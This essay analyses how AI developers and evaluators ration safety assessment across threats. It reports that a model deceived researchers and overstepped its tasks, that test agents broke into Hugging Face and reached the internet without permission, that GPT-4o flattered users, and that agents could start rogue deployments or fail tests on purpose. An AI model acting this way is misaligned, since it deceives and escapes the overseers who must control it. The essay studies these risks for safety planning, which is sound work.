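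OpenAI also gave up a finished product. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had reportedly tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and had already released GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna in September (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). It therefore had new models on sale while it held this one back, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

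The episode shows that a leading company can withhold a model for safety reasons in the middle of a race. It is weaker evidence about threats that nobody has examined, because OpenAI had a bad test result and a skipped assessment doesn't produce one. A company that withholds a release can also still train its next model.

In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Willison (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing down if it ever becomes necessary. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier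 Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

The signatories cited "intense competitive pressure", and their number suggests that many insiders believe the pressure is real. But some signatories run the companies that exert it. These chief executives can change a training schedule, while an ordinary engineer may be able to do little more than sign.

Amodei did so in November. Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that the delay helped Anthropic move staff into security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count is little indication of how serious the issues were. Still, Anthropic already employed people who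 could do this work and had assigned some of them to other things, so at least part of its shortage was chosen.

Amodei also proposed legally requiring companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily. Two analyses estimate how much such waits would delay later milestones.

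| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

The figures in the last column come from Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They explain that a wait gains so little time because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Their analysis and Lifland's both rely on models from the AI Futures Project, the group Lifland writes for, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay gains only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. None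 of these measures comes near the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

For evaluators, though, the number of working days before a company uses a model may matter more than the date of superintelligence. Fourteen days contain ten business days, the time METR had for its pre-release check of Claude Mythos 5.1. A 60-day wait would contain about 43, and a 90-day wait about 64. METR's eleven-week study of AI research at Anthropic would fit into 90 days but not 60. The extra time would help most with threats that arise when AI speeds up AI research, and less with misuse by customers, because the proposed wait restricts research use but not sales.

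David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, rejects Amodei's approach. In September he told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return, and argued that product liability rather than a government approval system should discipline them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He has since called the November plan regulatory capture (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier*), which means an industry bending regulation to serve its own interests.

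Sacks has a point about voluntary delay. Amodei recommends waiting at least 60 days but has adopted a 14-day wait, and no law stops Anthropic from waiting longer. He presumably chose the shorter wait because of what he thinks Anthropic would lose by waiting alone. The charge of regulatory capture is harder to assess. Large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones, but a wait that applies only to the most capable new models would mainly restrict the leaders. Liability also has limits, since a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its worth. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability alone would not give companies the right incentives.

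### Who may appeal to triage

Outside evaluators have the best claim that their shortage of safety effort is forced. METR did not choose the ten business days it had for Mythos 5.1, and working more slowly would not have moved the release date. It can reasonably examine the most important threats and leave others. But it does choose whether to accept such terms, and a company might present a hurried review as evidence that its model is safe. An evaluator that cites triage as its reason for skipping threats should therefore say which ones it skipped and who set the deadline.

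A developer's own safety staff are in a similar position if they cannot change the schedule. They may rank threats the way doctors in the hospital with too few ventilators rank patients. Their executives do not have the same excuse, because they control the schedule.

At government institutes, the shortage is partly forced and partly chosen. It is forced on the staff of the UK AI Security Institute, because they don't set companies' release dates or their own budget. Ministers and legislators have less of an excuse, because they could pay for more evaluators or require companies to delay releases. If a government gave its institute the power to hold back a model, the institute would also have to justify not using that power.

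Developers must first justify not delaying, and the events of 2026 make this difficult when the delay would last weeks or a few months. OpenAI withheld a model and remained a leading company. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delay, although one morning's trading is weak evidence about what investors will tolerate. A company has probably chosen the shortage of safety effort if it skips a serious threat that another month of work could have covered.

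If a company delayed for several years, however, rivals at home and abroad could overtake it long before the delay ended, and no single company can arrange the joint slowdown that would prevent this. In that case a developer can plausibly call the shortage of safety effort forced, provided it also shows why continuing to compete lowers the total risk. A company far behind the leaders would find that harder to show, because it has less influence to lose.

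METR suggested a way to make such a claim openly when it first promoted company safety policies in 2023. A developer could reserve the right to continue if less careful rivals were pressing ahead. If it used that right, it would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its development was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks the language was too strong, because evidence of danger tends to stay ambiguous for a long time. Anthropic's 2026 policy is milder. If the company goes ahead with a high-risk system, it must publish how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of its competitors, and what it has done to encourage regulation.

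Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China refused, and then as slowly as possible without losing to it. A developer could apply the same test to its own schedule by asking how much longer it could wait before losing the influence it cites as its reason for continuing. Until it has used that time, it cannot justify triage as a necessity, just as a hospital cannot if it has not yet asked nearby hospitals for help.

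## How is scarce assessment effort allocated now?

Nobody allocates assessment effort across the AI industry. Each developer lists in its safety framework the threats it will test its models for. Outside evaluators work on some of those threats, or on others they care about, with whatever time and access the developers give them. Researchers may still study a threat that is on no developer's list, but no developer has promised to assess it.

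### Which threats the frameworks track

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their analysis for the research organization GovAI. Anthropic tracks four threats in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The first is that a model could help somebody with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The second is that a model could help people make new ones that would otherwise take a world-leading specialist. The third is misaligned AI (AI with aims its developer did not intend) in settings where people rely on it heavily. The fourth is AI that automates the work of large research teams.

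OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and automated AI research and misalignment, which it groups together. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, lists four risks. METR (2025) has posted a developer's framework that uses the same four.

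| Threat | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked | Named |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Removed February 2026 | Moved to research April 2025 | Tracked | Named |
| Cyberattacks | References removed February 2026 | Tracked | Tracked | Named |
| Manipulation | Not listed | Dropped April 2025 | Added September 2025 | Named |
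| Automated AI research | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked | No category of its own |
| Misaligned AI | Own category since February 2026 | Research only | Merged with automated research April 2026 | Named, as loss of control |

All four lists include chemical and biological weapons, and all three companies track automated AI research. They agree on little else.

Anthropic's changes are the hardest to interpret. In March 2025 it added a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). The February 2026 rewrite left out radiological and nuclear risks. It also left out all mention of cyber operations, which Anthropic had listed as under active assessment but never made a formal category. Anthropic gave no reason, but Williams and Freund suggest that it may now think these risks are unlikely to end in catastrophe. The same rewrite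 added "high-stakes sabotage", the risk that a model with wide access to sensitive systems manipulates how its successors are trained or used. By July, Anthropic had renamed this category to refer to misaligned AI.

Anthropic may still test for a threat after removing it from the policy. It ran cybersecurity tests throughout 2026, including the ones in which its models got into real systems. Anthropic also says that the policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, and that it meets legal requirements through separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published one such document in May, and a developer that follows the EU Code still has to consider nuclear risks and manipulation. But somebody who reads only Anthropic's policy can't tell whether the company studied radiological threats and found them minor, or needed its staff elsewhere.

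Two leading developers also ranked the same threat very differently within six months. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its coming model Astra. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, so a very damaging cyberattack might not qualify.

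### Threats that are easy to measure

OpenAI gives the clearest account of how it chooses which risks to track. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, it tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. The April 2025 revision moved nuclear and radiological risks into a group for further research, and left persuasion to OpenAI's usage rules and its guidelines for model behavior. Five months later, Google instead expanded its risk document to cover models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, and said it had developed new tests for this, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

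A threat that nobody can measure fails the second criterion, however severe it is. Anthropic makes a similar choice within its category for automated research, which covers energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now, it tests only AI research. It gives three reasons: current models are probably best at this work, it is easier to assess than the other fields, and faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other threats.

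The third reason concerns the stakes and is a good one. The second concerns convenience, but it is also reasonable, since time is better spent on tests that give an answer. But if every developer reasons this way, no one assesses the threats that are hard to measure, such as loss of control. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, says that only the cyber category in OpenAI's framework triggers safeguards against misalignment.

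Google says it picked its categories because early research suggested that serious harm was most likely there. In April 2026 it added a lower tier of "tracked" levels, which prompt an assessment when harm would be significant but not yet severe. This tier covers weapons, as well as models that might be stealthy and aware enough of their situation to undermine human control. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI researcher welcomed the earlier attention but found the definition for stealthy models vague, with no indication of which tests would show that a model met it.

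Developers also limit how often they test. Anthropic used to run a full round of tests every three months. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Google repeats its full assessment for a new version of a model only if the version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and the improvement could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. Both rules save effort for the models most likely to need it, but they work less well when a model becomes more dangerous without becoming more capable.

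### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Outside evaluators have even less capacity than developers, so they must be more selective. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, is a good example of how to do this openly. METR asked whether AI agents working inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission, and how hard one would be to stop. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026, so the conclusions apply to the models the companies had then.

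Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored them. METR divided its question into three parts, which its *Progress Report* (2026) describes.

- **Means.** METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure, to find out what the agents could do.
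- **Motive.** METR collected incidents in which agents had deceived people or overstepped their instructions. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations or to benchmarks of how models tend to behave.
- **Opportunity.** METR examined the companies' safeguards. One tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile model, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

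METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it robust against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected this to change within months.

METR's assessment covered misalignment in AI that companies use internally. It excluded misuse by customers, such as making a biological weapon, and METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Because the question was narrow and the access was good, METR could put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. For this threat, it now considers periodic reviews of a whole company more promising than tests of one model at its release. A model can do damage inside a company before its public release, so testing at release may be too late.

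METR also disclosed what it gave up to get this access. A company could leave the pilot without METR announcing it until the company approved its private information for publication, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and withdrew. Companies could remove private details, and METR noted the removal only if it thought the details were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment. However, no company had the right to approve the final report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

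### How much time and access evaluators get

No comparable figures seem to exist across companies for how long outsiders get to test a model. The known figures mostly concern METR and Anthropic, and they vary with the kind of work. METR's pre-release check of Claude Mythos 5.1 took ten business days, METR's tester inside Anthropic had three weeks, and METR's autumn study of AI research at Anthropic ran for eleven weeks. Under Anthropic's policy, an outside reviewer of a risk report gets 30 days to publish comments.

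Anthropic must get this outside review in only two situations: when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has removed information that an outside safety researcher would consider important, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, asks for it. Anthropic says it is working toward regular outside review, and METR's reviews during 2026 suggest that the company does more than the minimum. Different reviewers may take different sections, provided that someone outside the company reads each one. Dividing the work this way is a sensible use of scarce specialists, but it could leave nobody outside the company with a view of the total risk.

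The GovAI commentary on Google's framework points out that Google says only that it may involve outsiders where appropriate, without specifying when, in what role or with what information. Evaluators who can't predict their access can't plan which threats to cover, and will probably cover the ones that are quick to test.

### What narrow test plans missed

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows what can happen when a test plan leaves something out. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

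Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behavior, had experts try the model by hand, checked its safety, and gave it to a small group of users. The safety checks that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm caused by malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The automated results looked good and the trial users liked the model, but some of the expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed this vague concern against the good results and decided to launch.

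The rollout began on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday, OpenAI staff could see that something was wrong, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let behavior problems block a launch even when it can't measure them precisely.

A larger safety budget might not have prevented this. OpenAI already employed people who understood the problem, but their work wasn't part of the launch process. User approval was also a poor test for sycophancy, since people tend to approve of sycophantic models. And the update changed the model's manner more than its abilities, so a rule like Google's, which is based on capability gains, might not have required a new assessment. OpenAI caught the mistake within days because millions of people could see it, but they couldn't have helped it catch a fault that stayed hidden.

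A more serious case was an escape that led OpenAI to pause training. During internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had aimed its system for monitoring models' reasoning at the work it considered riskiest, which was training frontier models and using them inside the company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the monitoring did not cover all other work. It did not cover these tests, even though OpenAI ran them with reduced safeguards to find out what the models could do.

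OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved the system with hindsight after the incident. OpenAI also estimates that wider monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use, which helps explain why it had been selective about what it monitored.

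OpenAI staff also ranked some warnings too low. In late May, one team noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, responders to a related outage did not know how significant the earlier signs were, and the tests resumed. This is undertriage in the medical sense, and OpenAI has responded by accepting more overtriage. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

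Some threats arise outside the model itself. VentureBeat counted four incidents within 50 days in the software supply chains of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta: three attacks and one packaging mistake. It reports that no system card, a developer's account of how it tested a model, had ever covered the release systems involved. Ordinary security teams may have covered those systems.

These cases are on record because something went wrong. Developers also skip many tests that would have found nothing, and nobody counts those, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often a narrow plan fails. But they suggest that a plan should leave room for an experienced tester's doubts and for warnings that fit no category.

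### How money and authority change the choice

So far the developers have at least intended to assess serious threats. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, considers what happens when that intention weakens and describes four regimes.

- In the *safety case* regime, a developer is cautious enough to want less than a 1% chance that its AI escapes in the first year of use, and less than 5% if the AI is trying hard to get past the safeguards.
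- A *rushed reasonable developer* cares about safety but has little time for careful work.
- A *rushed unreasonable developer* is incompetent at safety and unwilling to put much effort into it.
- In an *existential war*, a developer is as afraid of its enemy as of an AI takeover, and accepts far greater risks.

Shlegeris is most interested in a version of the third, in which ten employees worry about misalignment and the rest of the company doesn't take it very seriously. The ten can gather evidence of danger to win over their colleagues, put safety measures in place, or do research that makes later models more trustworthy. They have little political capital, so whatever they do has to require few resources and not get in anyone's way. He thinks they could still reduce the risk substantially, particularly if people outside the company do research they can use.

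Shlegeris imagines that the team of ten might have 3% of the company's computing power, a figure that commenters on his essay disputed. A share proportional to headcount would be about 1%, since the company might have 1,000 researchers. One commenter, who had persuaded Shlegeris to go higher, argued that the team could get more because much of its work would be obviously reasonable and useful for other purposes too. Another thought 0.3% more likely, because safety work needs less computing power than building models and the company would value it less. A third doubted that a careless company would give 3% to a subject it didn't care about.

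OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. A team that used all its computing power for monitoring could therefore cover models using 15% of the company's total if it had 3%, but only 1.5% if it had 0.3%. The commenter who proposed 0.3% did not think the number mattered much, since a team could do useful safety work with that. The commenter's main objection was that almost any useful work disrupts what everyone else is doing. If that is right, the ten people need authority more than computing power, and they would do best to choose threats where a test that needs few resources could produce evidence their managers would find hard to ignore.

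*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts scenarios by how much time they allow, and adds a Plan E for the worst case.

| Plan | Where the time comes from | Lead time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | A leading company that uses up its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team with little support | Little or none |
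| E | Almost nobody makes an effort | None |

Under Plan A, researchers might have time to develop the measurements the field lacks. METR's study took eleven weeks. Under Plan C, evaluators could run three studies of that length in a row if the company had nine months, but could not finish even one if it had two. Under Plan E, there is hardly any assessment to allocate, and the priority is to persuade people that assessment is needed.

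Greenblatt's estimates of AI takeover risk range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. These are one person's guesses, but if they are even roughly right, gaining time could matter more than ranking the threats well. Greenblatt still thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D, given how likely he considers each situation. That makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important, because they would decide what to examine.

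### What AI safety leaders would prioritize

Many leaders in the field would direct extra effort elsewhere. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk rated whether the field should put more or less effort into various problems, on a scale from −2 to +2. Work on people using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state, scored highest, at 0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more of it. Work on takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14, mainly because respondents who expect human-level AI to arrive later wanted less. When respondents could choose up to three areas for significant new investment, only 15% chose technical safety research, and many more chose advocacy and policy.

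None of the frameworks compared above has a separate category for people seizing power with AI. Anthropic comes closest, recommending that companies with very capable models be able to stop even their own chief executive from misusing them. Developers have therefore hardly begun to test for the leaders' top-priority risk, and they may be badly placed to judge it because their own executives could be the ones seizing power.

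The survey is weak evidence about which threat is worst. Critics pointed out that the organizers had invited people with similar views, and that widely read papers for the summit had promoted this topic. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the papers. The question also asked about changes from the present level, so a low score may mean only that a problem already gets a fair share. One respondent wanted to spend less on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies were likely to deal with it. A developer could apply the same reasoning to a threat from its own model only if those agencies had enough access to test it.

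## Should effort go where it averts the most harm?

Developers and outside evaluators choose which threats to assess for different reasons, including practical ones such as how easy a threat is to measure. A utilitarian rule would have them all allocate effort to avert as much total expected harm as possible. Doctors have long used rules of this kind in disasters, and have disagreed about what "the most harm averted" means.

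### The rule in medicine

In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) examine eight principles for sharing out treatments such as organs and vaccines. They call a principle *insufficient* if it leaves out something morally relevant, and *flawed* if it lets something irrelevant affect the decision. A good system can include insufficient principles but not flawed ones.

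| Aim | Principle | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Treat people equally | Lottery | Include |
| Treat people equally | First come, first served | Exclude: favors the wealthy and well connected |
| Favor the worst off | Sickest first | Exclude: ignores those who will be as sick later |
| Favor the worst off | Youngest first | Include |
| Maximize total benefits | Save the most lives | Include |
| Maximize total benefits | Save the most life-years | Include |
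| Promote and reward usefulness | Priority to people who can help others | Include only in some public health emergencies |
| Promote and reward usefulness | Priority to people who have made sacrifices | Include only for irreplaceable people who have suffered serious losses |

The two utilitarian principles can conflict. Suppose doctors can save either one 20-year-old, who would live another 60 years, or three 70-year-olds, who would each live another 10. Saving the most lives favors the three, but saving the most life-years favors the one, by 60 years to 30. Persad and colleagues think it is unclear which choice is right and consider both principles relevant but insufficient. Neither depends on who benefits, so an extra year counts the same for someone who has had a long life as for someone who would otherwise die young. Their proposal, the "complete lives system", combines both principles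 with a lottery, priority to the young and, in emergencies, priority to people who can help others. It gives the best chances to people between about 15 and 40.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, two of the three gave the utilitarian aims more weight. In *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19*, Emanuel, Persad and colleagues (2020) called maximizing benefits the most important value in a pandemic. They argued that because doctors in an emergency have little time or information, they should first try to save the most patients, and compare life-years only between patients who are about equally likely to survive. Patients who would recover only with treatment come ahead of those who would probably die even with it and those who would probably recover without it. Doctors choose between patients with similar prognoses by lottery. Emanuel and colleagues would even let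 doctors take a ventilator from one patient to save another with a better prognosis.

Rhodes, in *Pandemic Justice*, objects that the values behind these recommendations are inconsistent with each other. They do conflict, but Emanuel and colleagues avoid much of the conflict by ranking them. Saving more lives may also conflict with saving more life-years less often than the example of the 20-year-old suggests. In the simulations in *Investigating Ethical Tradeoffs in Crisis Standards of Care*, ventilator protocols that saved more lives on average also saved more life-years.

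*Utilitarianism and the pandemic* (Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson, 2020) lists three things a doctor has to estimate to save the greatest number, and treats length of life as a further consideration.

- **Probability.** If one group of patients has a 90% chance of recovery and another has 10%, treating ten people from the first group saves nine, and treating ten from the second saves one.
- **Duration.** A patient who needs a ventilator for four weeks uses the time in which four others could each have had it for one week.
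- **Resources.** A treatment that needs three staff members for one patient may cost two other patients their treatment.

The relevant probability is the difference treatment makes, which *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* calls the increment in chance of survival. A patient whose chance of survival rises from 90% to 95% on a ventilator gains much less from it than one whose chance rises from 10% to 50%, despite having a better prognosis.

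### A priority index for threats

Evaluators can make similar estimates for threats and combine them in a priority index:

priority index = (p × L × d × m) / c

- *p* is the chance that the threat is real.
- *L* is the loss if the threat is real and nobody acts.
- *d* is the chance that the assessment detects a real threat.
- *m* is the share of the loss that people then avert.
- *c* is the cost of the assessment in evaluator-weeks.

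The numerator is the expected harm averted, and dividing it by *c* gives the harm averted per week of work. Together, *d* and *m* correspond to the increase in survival, and *c* corresponds to weeks on the ventilator. Choosing a unit for *L* requires a value judgment, as choosing between lives and life-years does, because evaluators have to measure a death and an unfairly rejected job application on the same scale. The formula also omits losses from false alarms, which a fuller version would subtract.

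Suppose a team has 70 evaluator-weeks to assess four threats, and assessing all four fully would take 130. These figures, like the others in this example, are invented. "Biased screening" is a model that unfairly rejects job applicants, and "hidden misalignment" is a model that conceals aims its developer did not intend. Assume that part of an assessment averts a proportional part of the harm, and that work beyond *c*, the number of weeks a full assessment takes, adds nothing.

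| Threat | p | L | p × L | d | m | c | Harm averted | Priority index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon help | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 40 | 48 | 1.2 |
| Cyberattack | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 20 | 22.5 | 1.125 |
| Biased screening | 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | 5.76 | 0.576 |
| Hidden misalignment | 0.05 | 10,000 | 500 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 60 | 15 | 0.25 |

The team works down the last column until its weeks run out. It spends 40 weeks on bioweapon help, 20 on cyberattack and 10 on biased screening, averting a total harm of 48 + 22.5 + 5.76 = 76.26. No other plan averts more, because moving a week to hidden misalignment would avert 0.25 there but give up at least 0.576 elsewhere.

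If the team instead ranks threats by expected loss (*p* × *L*), it assesses hidden misalignment first. That assessment takes 60 weeks and averts a loss of 15. The remaining 10 weeks cover a quarter of the bioweapon assessment and avert another 12. The total is only 27, even though hidden misalignment has by far the largest expected loss.

Ranking by expected loss is a mainstream mistake. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the international risk management standard ISO 31000 for the advice to rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact and then allocate mitigation effort in proportion to expected harm. If the team divided its 70 weeks in that proportion, it would reduce expected harm by about 32.5.

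*Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets* (Cox, 2012) found in simulations that simple formulas, such as probability times impact, sometimes achieved as little as 60% of the best possible risk reduction for a given budget. An index of risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98% to 100%, except when budgets were so small that they covered very few risks. In the example above, ranking by expected loss achieves only 35% of the best total because the invented figures pair the largest expected loss with the weakest test. This mismatch may be less severe for real threats.

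The government of New South Wales, Australia, used nearly the same index to rank rescue projects for 368 threatened species (Brazill-Boast, Williams and colleagues, 2018, *A large-scale application of project prioritization to threatened species investment*). Officials and 262 experts estimated how much each project would raise the species' chance of surviving for 100 years, multiplied this by the project's likelihood of success, and divided by its cost. Funding the 100 top-ranked projects would cost about 5% as much per year as funding all 368. Costs varied more than a thousandfold and accounted for much of the ranking. This is encouraging for evaluators, who can probably estimate their own working time better than the chance of a catastrophe.

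Evaluators can also raise the index by reducing the effort each assessment takes. EU law requires regulators to weigh what a test reveals against its burden on the developer. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) discuss how to do this, and suggest starting with tests that take little effort and moving to more demanding ones only if the results are unclear or worrying. One of their examples is a cybersecurity test that gives the model direct access to the vulnerable code. Success is only a weak sign of danger, but a model that clearly fails is unlikely to manage a real attack.

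Suppose a test like this takes four weeks and reliably clears any model that poses no cyberattack threat. In the example, that happens half the time, so the team needs the 20-week assessment only for the other half. The average time falls from 20 weeks to 14, and the index rises from 1.125 to about 1.6, the highest of the four. The saving depends on the model trying its best, because a dangerous model that failed on purpose would also be cleared after four weeks.

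### Threats that nobody can test well

The best plan gives hidden misalignment no time. In triage terms it is *expectant*, because the available effort is unlikely to reduce the harm. But this result depends mostly on the test. If *d* rises from 0.1 to 0.5, a full assessment averts 75 instead of 15, and the index rises to 1.25, which puts hidden misalignment first. The best plan then spends 60 weeks on it and 10 on bioweapon help, and averts 87 in total. Even a *d* of 0.25 would move hidden misalignment ahead of biased screening.

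Setting such a threat aside is also more dangerous than setting aside a patient, because a misaligned model could harm everyone, including the people the other assessments protected. Before any assessment, the four threats carry an expected loss of 658. The best plan reduces it to about 582, of which 500 comes from the threat the team ignored.

Research on better tests may therefore be worth more than another assessment with a poor test. Research that is certain to raise *d* to 0.5 in time for the current assessment would be worth up to about nine of the team's 70 weeks. With a 50% chance of success, it would be worth about six. But a good test can often be reused on later models. If the team faces the same choice for four models in a row, research that is certain to succeed would be worth almost 35 weeks, half the first budget. An index calculated for one model at a time leaves out most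 of this value.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives some support for putting research first. It says that current tests are in general insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behavior, and that work on better evaluations of dangerous capabilities may be critical within several months. Evaluators can get closer to a model's worst behavior by testing versions that don't refuse requests or by giving the model tools, but established methods still cannot provide high confidence about the worst case.

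Doctors and conservationists have made similar allowances. Emanuel and colleagues favored reserving some scarce COVID-19 tests for public health surveillance, because knowing how the virus spread could help researchers direct other treatments. New South Wales did not rank species it knew too little about and put them in a separate "data-deficient" stream instead. Persad and colleagues suggest that a lottery could ensure that nobody is seen as beyond saving. An AI evaluator could likewise keep research on tests out of the main ranking, whether or not every threat should also be guaranteed a minimum of effort.

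Some research on tests will fail, and saying "more research is needed" is an easy way to avoid a hard choice. A team that sets a threat aside for research should be able to say what the new test would detect that the current one misses, and how many weeks of work that improvement is worth.

### Guessed inputs

Critics can fairly object that nobody knows *p*, *L*, *d* or *m*. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that capability tests measure what a model can do, not the risk it poses, and that there is little guidance on how to infer risk from capability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same gap for biological and chemical weapons. Studies of how much AI helps people develop real weapons are rare, expensive and legally difficult, so it is unclear whether current evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk.

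Asking more experts helps only a little. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organizations carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The estimate for dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5%, with a confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average, and the whole panel could be wrong. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies. Many of the risks also have similar estimates, so differences in *d*, *m* and *c* matter more for ranking them.

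A bad guess matters only if it changes the plan. In the example, bioweapon help and cyberattack have almost the same index, but their order doesn't matter because the team has time for both. Errors about hidden misalignment matter more. If its true probability were 25% instead of 5%, it should have come first, and the best plan would have averted 87. The team's plan still averts 76.26, so the mistake loses 12% of the possible benefit. If the true probability were 50%, the best plan would have averted 162, and the team would have lost more than half of the possible benefit. Ranking by the index can therefore work despite some bad guesses, but not when the probability of the largest threat is wrong by a factor of ten.

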